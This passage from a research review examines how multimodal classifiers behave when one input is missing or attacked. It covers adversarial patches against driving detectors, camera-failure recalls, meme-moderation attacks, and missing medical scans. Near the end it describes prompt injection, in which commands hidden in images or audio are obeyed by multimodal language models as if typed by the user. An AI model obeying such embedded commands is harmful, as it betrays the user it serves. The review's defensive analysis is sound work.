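The method, which combines three training tasks with a layer search, reached 73.3 per cent. With 30 per cent of the texts available, it reached 77.5 per cent, while switching between two ordinary models would give 77.6. The elaborate training did only as well as switching.

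Switching between models requires more storage and training time. The increase is modest with two inputs, which need only two extra models. With many inputs, a designer could keep models only for the most likely patterns of missing inputs, or one for each input, but the classifier would then ignore some of the inputs that are still present.

The system also has to detect the failure, which is hard if a broken sensor keeps sending data. Li and colleagues tested a classifier that learns to detect when an input is missing and then relies on the other one. On AVE, detection raised accuracy without video from 13.1 to 23.8 per cent but lowered accuracy on complete clips from 77.5 to 70.6 per cent, perhaps because the detector also rejected intact inputs. UME-MMA, which needs no detector, scored 36.3 per cent without video and 79.8 per cent on complete clips.

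The last option is to give no prediction. On Food-101 with a tenth of the texts, a system that answered only complete samples would be right on 91.9 per cent of its answers, but it would leave nine samples in ten unanswered. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a correct answer be worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model with accuracy a should answer only if

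a > (1 − a) × c

For the image-only model, which has an accuracy of 0.715, this means c must be below 2.5. If a mistake does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should give no answer when the text is missing.

Declining to classify only the doubtful samples would lose fewer correct answers, but it requires a confidence score that falls when accuracy does, and LLaVA's did not reliably fall when pictures were missing. A cruder rule is to decide in advance, for each pattern of missing inputs, whether the system should answer. In the crop task, FullCo scored 78.8 from optical images alone and 33.5 from terrain alone, so a designer might reasonably let the system answer in the first case and send the second to a person.

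## Which of these threats do real systems face?

The remedy a system needs depends on the failures it will face in use. Blinded and missing cameras on road vehicles have already led to recalls and an investigation of nine crashes. Most of the evidence for deliberate attacks on one input comes from tests on stored data, though a few demonstrations used physical objects.

The evidence comes in three kinds, which differ in strength. In a dataset test, researchers alter or remove an input in recorded data, so they control everything about the failure. In a physical or live demonstration, a real sensor has to record the altered object, or a running system has to process it. The biometric studies that used physical fake fingerprints belong in this category. A documented failure in service happened during ordinary use and appears in an official record or a statement by the manufacturer.

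### Driving: a patch in the camera image

*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attacker could defeat camera-lidar detectors through the cameras alone. Lidar usually contributes more to these detectors because it measures distance directly, but cameras are cheaper to attack. The attack used an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers part of the scene. The attacker knew the whole model but did not alter the lidar data.

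The patch was placed on the back of a car to hide that car in one version, and on the road to hide everything nearby in the other. For the car test, the table gives the target car's average detection score, which is the detector's confidence that the car is there. For the road test, it gives the mean average precision (mAP) over all objects. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Target car, clean | Patch on the car | All objects, clean | Patch on the road |
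|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

With the patch on the car, the average score of the six fusion models fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while their detection of other objects hardly changed. BEVFormer, which has no lidar, ended at 0.095. Five of the fusion models scored only slightly higher, even though each had a clean lidar scan of the car. Yang, Lin and colleagues found the same weakness with small changes to every pixel. However, a low score does not always mean a missed car, because that depends on the threshold at which the driving system acts.

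The patch on the road harmed only two of the six fusion models. BEVFusion-PKU's score fell from 0.824 to 0.353, and BEVFusion-MIT's fell from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four models' scores changed by at most 0.012. Cheng and colleagues quote the fall from 0.824 to 0.353 for both affected models together, but in their results those figures are for BEVFusion-PKU alone.

The researchers trace this difference to the image encoder. The two vulnerable models use a transformer, whose attention connects distant parts of an image, so a pattern on the road can affect the features of a pedestrian several metres away. Most of the others use a convolutional network, which works on small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional encoder, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects themselves. This supports their explanation, though it comes from a map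 of sensitive areas rather than a repeat of the attack.

For the physical test, the researchers printed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch, laid it on a closed road and asked three people to stand where pedestrians had stood in a dataset scene. They photographed the scene with a phone on a tripod, then replaced the front camera images in 30 dataset frames with these photographs. They left the other camera images and the lidar data unchanged. The pedestrians' average score was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it. The score on the original images was 0.673, so replacing the images had almost no effect by itself.

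The test shows that the pattern still works after printing and photography, but not that a car would miss the pedestrians. No lidar scanned the patch, no vehicle moved, and the researchers tested only BEVFusion-PKU, the model they had designed the patch for. In the dataset tests, they tested each patch on frames from the same scenes as the frames used to design it.

Distance limits the road patch further. In another test on BEVFusion-PKU, a larger patch reduced mAP by 59 per cent at 9 metres, by 9 per cent at 9.5 metres and hardly at all at 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so it would normally have detected the pedestrians before the patch took effect. The patch is more dangerous to a car waiting at a junction or moving slowly, which is the situation Cheng and colleagues had in mind. A patch on the vehicle ahead works from further away. In simulation, a 1-metre-square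 patch reduced DeepInteraction's score for that vehicle from 0.655 to 0.146 at 15 metres.

Cheng and colleagues argue that errors in every frame would also disrupt the parts of a driving system that track objects and predict their movement, but they did not test a complete system. They also note that the public driving systems Apollo and Autoware used late fusion at the time, which none of the six models did. There is therefore good evidence for the attack from datasets and partial evidence from a physical demonstration.

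### Driving: recalls and investigations

Official records contain more about cameras that stop working properly. The largest case concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Some records also show that FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

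These crashes show how hard it is to detect a degraded input, although they are not failures of fusion, because FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla had installed software to detect such inputs when it began to phase out radar in 2021. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to that software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes, because limits in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for them.

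The investigation is also the closest thing to a real-world test of removing a modality, in this case radar. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" and for any comparisons of the system's performance before and after the removal. The document's title suggests that someone at Tesla had considered what radar contributed, but it does not show that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. By the time of the letter, NHTSA had moved the case to a more detailed stage, which covers 3.2 million vehicles according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

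An earlier Tesla recall concerned a single blocked camera. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* explains that some cars did not check whether the camera in the pillar beside the front door was blocked while certain steering features were on. A United Nations regulation requires the car to alert the driver and refuse to change lanes when this camera is blocked. Tesla argued that the fault posed no unreasonable risk because its cameras' views overlap. But the cars' type approval required each camera to be assessed in isolation, so the overlap did not excuse the missing alert. This rule is sensible because trained models often fail to use the redundancy in their inputs.

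Sensors can also fail because of the scene in front of them. Ford recalled nearly 255,000 SUVs in 2026 because a module that processes camera images could overload and restart. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* attributes the fault to tracking many moving objects in dense traffic. The driver could then lose the rear camera image, collision warnings, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring, according to WardsAuto (2026). The fault was rare, affecting fewer than one in a thousand of one recent model, and Ford knew of no accidents. But a test that removes one input at random would not reflect that the fault was most likely around many pedestrians and vehicles, or that it could disable several functions at once.

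Smoke can also impair cameras and lidar together, since both depend on light. In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the resulting recall of 105 vehicles, whose software might not detect heavy smoke. The report does not attribute the incident to a particular sensor, so this recall is weaker evidence about missing inputs than the Ford recall.

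A crash involving a car with several kinds of sensor does not by itself show that one of them failed, because the software can misjudge what working sensors record. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), documents two crashes in which cars using Ford's BlueCruise system, which combines cameras and radar, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. According to WardsAuto, the NTSB found that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes.

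Neither the recalls nor the Tesla investigation concerns a deliberate attack. For a carmaker, glare, dirt, smoke and overloaded electronics are the failures with a record of harm or near misses. Checking each sensor for these failures would also help against an attacker who blocks one.

### Content moderation

Someone who posts a meme controls the picture, the words and any caption. They can attack a moderation system through any or all of these, so they would choose a uni-modal attack only because it is easier. The system has to read the meme's words from the picture, so a single change to the picture could affect both the image and text inputs.

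*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers on Hateful Memes against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The table shows how many of its correctly classified memes each model misclassified after the attack.

| What the attacker has | Image altered | Text altered |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 98% | 25–30% |
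| The training data | 44% | 16–19% |
| A public component of the model | 45% | – |
| No access | 12–17% | 9–15% |

The result for a public component matters most in practice, because companies often build classifiers from published parts. Some of the models used a freely available object detector without retraining it. An attacker with that detector did as much damage as one who had the training data and could build a similar classifier. Retraining the component on private data removes this advantage, although it doesn't make the model robust.

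The classifiers depended mainly on text, yet attacks on the image did more damage. This is another case where the input a model relies on most is not the easiest to attack. But the text attacks only altered characters, for example with typing errors and emojis, while the image attacks could change every pixel slightly. Replacing whole words might have made the text attacks more damaging than the image attacks, as it did for film reviews.

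When an attacker with access to the training data altered both inputs, one mid-fusion model got 73 per cent of its previously correct answers wrong, and an early-fusion model got 67 per cent wrong. Because the person posting controls both inputs, these figures are a better measure of the threat than the results for a single input. *HateProof* (2023) also found image attacks more severe overall, across three datasets. Its two defences, adversarial training and contrastive learning (which trains a model to keep matching examples close together), worked best together and helped against most attacks on two of the datasets.

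These percentages make the models look more accurate before the attack than they were. The models classified only 60 to 70 per cent of clean memes correctly, and random guessing would get half right. If clean accuracy was 65 per cent and the attack made 44 per cent of the correct answers wrong, the model would classify only 36 per cent of all memes correctly both before and after the attack. The figures also combine two errors, hateful memes classified as harmless and harmless memes classified as hateful. Only the first helps someone evade a filter, and the averages do not show how common it was.

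People can also change a classifier's answer by adding text. *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions* (2022) tested this on social media posts, using a language model to generate extra text that described the picture or expanded on the original message. The added text was relevant to the post but designed to cause errors. The table shows F1 scores for sorting posts about disasters into five categories and Reddit posts into four emotions.

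| Added text | Disaster posts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.793 |
| A random web address | 0.705 | 0.773 |
| An automatic caption of the picture | 0.666–0.673 | 0.651–0.671 |
| The description of a similar picture | 0.642 | 0.665 |
| Text written to cause errors | 0.564 | 0.614 |

An ordinary caption of the picture, which adds almost no information to the post, caused a drop more than a third as large as the largest one on disaster posts and at least two thirds as large on Reddit posts. Much of the weakness can therefore appear without an attacker. A volunteer who describes a photograph of a flooded street at length could make the post harder to classify, so a relief organisation might overlook it.

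Human judges rated the altered disaster posts nearly as realistic as genuine ones (3.38 against 3.61 out of 5). The difference was not statistically significant, though a study of 100 posts could have missed a small effect. The researchers warn that their method does not produce meaningful text for hateful memes, where the picture and words are less directly related, so the results should not be applied to hate speech.

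All three moderation studies tested research models on datasets of stored posts, so they don't show how often people defeat a real platform's filters this way.

### Medical records and scans

Medical inputs are often absent because of the patient's condition. A doctor who suspects nothing serious may not order a scan, while a patient in intensive care may be too unstable to move to the scanner. A missing scan can therefore indicate either good or poor health, and a classifier may learn from it.

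Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Data are missing completely at random if every patient has the same chance of lacking the scan. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on facts in the record, such as age. They are missing not at random if it also depends on something unrecorded, such as how ill the patient looked or what the scan would have shown. Most tests with missing inputs create the first kind. MuteBench, for example, removed each channel with a fixed probability.

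Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that doctors order a scan for 90 per cent of these and for 25 per cent of the others. Then 620 patients have no scan, and only 20 of them are ill. By Bayes' theorem,

P(ill | no scan) = P(no scan | ill) × P(ill) / P(no scan) = 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.62 = 0.03

If a researcher instead deleted 62 per cent of the scans at random, 20 per cent of the patients without a scan would be ill, the same share as in the whole group. A classifier trained on those data would learn that a missing scan is unrelated to illness. It would then overestimate the risk for real patients without scans about sixfold when it had little other information about them.

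Random deletion can also make a model look slightly less accurate than it will be in use, or much more accurate. Suppose a model that uses only written notes recognises 60 per cent of ill patients and 90 per cent of healthy ones, whether or not they have a scan. For patients without scans, it would be right 84 per cent of the time in a test with random deletion and 89 per cent of the time in the hospital just described. But if the scans were missing because patients were too ill to move, and 80 per cent of those without one had the disease, it would be right for only 66 per cent of them.

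Training on the hospital's real pattern of missing scans solves part of the problem, but the model can then learn that patients without a scan are usually healthy, which is true as long as doctors keep ordering scans in the same way. If the scanner breaks down for a day, 20 per cent of the patients without a scan will be ill, and the model may still predict as if only 3 per cent were. Moving the model to a hospital where doctors order scans differently could have a similar effect.

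A simple precaution is to record why an input is missing and use different placeholders for a scan that nobody ordered and one that failed to arrive. The model can then learn from the doctor's decision without treating a technical fault as if it were one. Weighting the complete records, as *ICYM2I* does, can correct some of the bias when recorded facts explain who gets a scan, but not the bias that comes from unrecorded reasons.

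These numbers are only an illustration, and the size of the effect will differ between hospitals and diseases. The measured evidence on missing medical inputs and on attacks, including the 2025 study of chest X-rays and reports, comes from datasets, and none of it includes a demonstration in a working hospital. Naturally missing inputs deserve attention because the way hospitals collect data makes them a more likely problem than an attacker who alters an X-ray by a few intensity levels.

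### General-purpose encoders and language models

Many newer systems use a unified encoder instead of training an encoder for each task. A unified encoder turns images, sounds and other inputs into vectors in one shared space. To classify a recording, the system compares the recording's vector with a vector for each class, usually derived from text, and chooses the closest class. A weakness in a popular encoder can therefore affect many systems built on it.

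Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, attacked three such encoders with a standard set of four attack methods. Each test used only one input, so there was no clean input to offset the attack. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the encoders, with attacks changing each input value by up to 2/255. LanguageBind does not accept point clouds, the sets of 3D points that lidar produces.

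| Input | UniBind, clean | UniBind, attacked | LanguageBind, clean | LanguageBind, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9 | 4.0 | 75.4 | 7.0 |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3 | 20.3 | 71.5 | 0.4 |
| Point clouds (ModelNet40) | 71.8 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Thermal images (LLVIP) | 72.9 | 8.9 | 80.3 | 21.3 |
| Audio (ESC-50) | 70.6 | 7.7 | 94.7 | 10.9 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that inputs other than images and video, such as audio and point clouds, are especially vulnerable. In their results, the attack removed all the accuracy on point clouds, which supports this conclusion, but it removed less of the accuracy on audio than on images (89 against 95 per cent in UniBind, with the same order in LanguageBind). Video was the most robust of these inputs in UniBind and the least robust in LanguageBind, so the ranking depends on the encoder. Any ranking is also doubtful because the attack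 used the same budget for such different inputs.

The clearer finding is that every input was vulnerable to attack, so designers who add a second input to one of these encoders can't assume that either is hard to attack. Liao and colleagues also trained small extra layers on attacked examples while leaving the encoders unchanged, and report improvements of up to 47.3 per cent at twice this budget, again in tests on datasets.

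Multimodal language models can also serve as classifiers, for instance when a moderator asks one whether a post breaks the rules. They often contain encoders pretrained on images or sound alone, and *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* explains that attacks designed for ordinary image or audio classifiers can carry over to these models. Evtimov and colleagues measured the same risk for public components.

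Language models face a risk that ordinary classifiers do not, because they follow instructions. Someone can hide a command in an image or recording, and the model may obey it as if the user had typed it. Such an attack alters only one input, but the harm comes from the meaning of the command, so a perturbation budget is a poor measure of the threat, and a certificate against small pixel changes would not cover it.

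Of the 65 studies of these models that the survey describes in detail, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. More than half (36) assume a black-box attacker, which fits commercial models whose weights are secret. These counts don't measure how often models fail. Liao and colleagues tested three encoders published in 2023 and 2024, so we can't assume their results hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

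### Likely threats by system

For each use, the table shows who controls each input, what can go missing, and the strongest kind of evidence. The last column gives the response that seems most reasonable given that evidence.

| System | Who controls the inputs | What can be absent or degraded | Strongest evidence | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | The maker chooses the sensors, but anyone can place an object in front of them | Any sensor, especially in glare, dust, smoke or dense traffic | Failures in service for impaired cameras; a partial physical demonstration for attacks | Check each sensor separately, warn the driver early, and restrict manoeuvres or stop when one fails |
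| Content moderation | The person posting controls both picture and text | Captions or other parts, by that person's choice | Dataset tests | Test attacks on both inputs together, retrain public components, and send doubtful posts to a person |
| Medical classification | Hospital staff and equipment | Scans and tests, often for reasons related to the patient's condition | Dataset tests | Record why an input is absent, test on naturally incomplete records, and retest after a change of hospital or practice |
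| Face and fingerprint checks | The person seeking access presents both | Either trait, if the person withholds it or blocks a sensor | Physical demonstrations with fakes | Require each trait to pass separately, and use another check if one is missing |
| General-purpose encoders and language models | Whoever supplies the file, often a stranger | Any input the user leaves out | Dataset tests | Test each input alone, ignore commands found inside files, and state when an expected input is missing |
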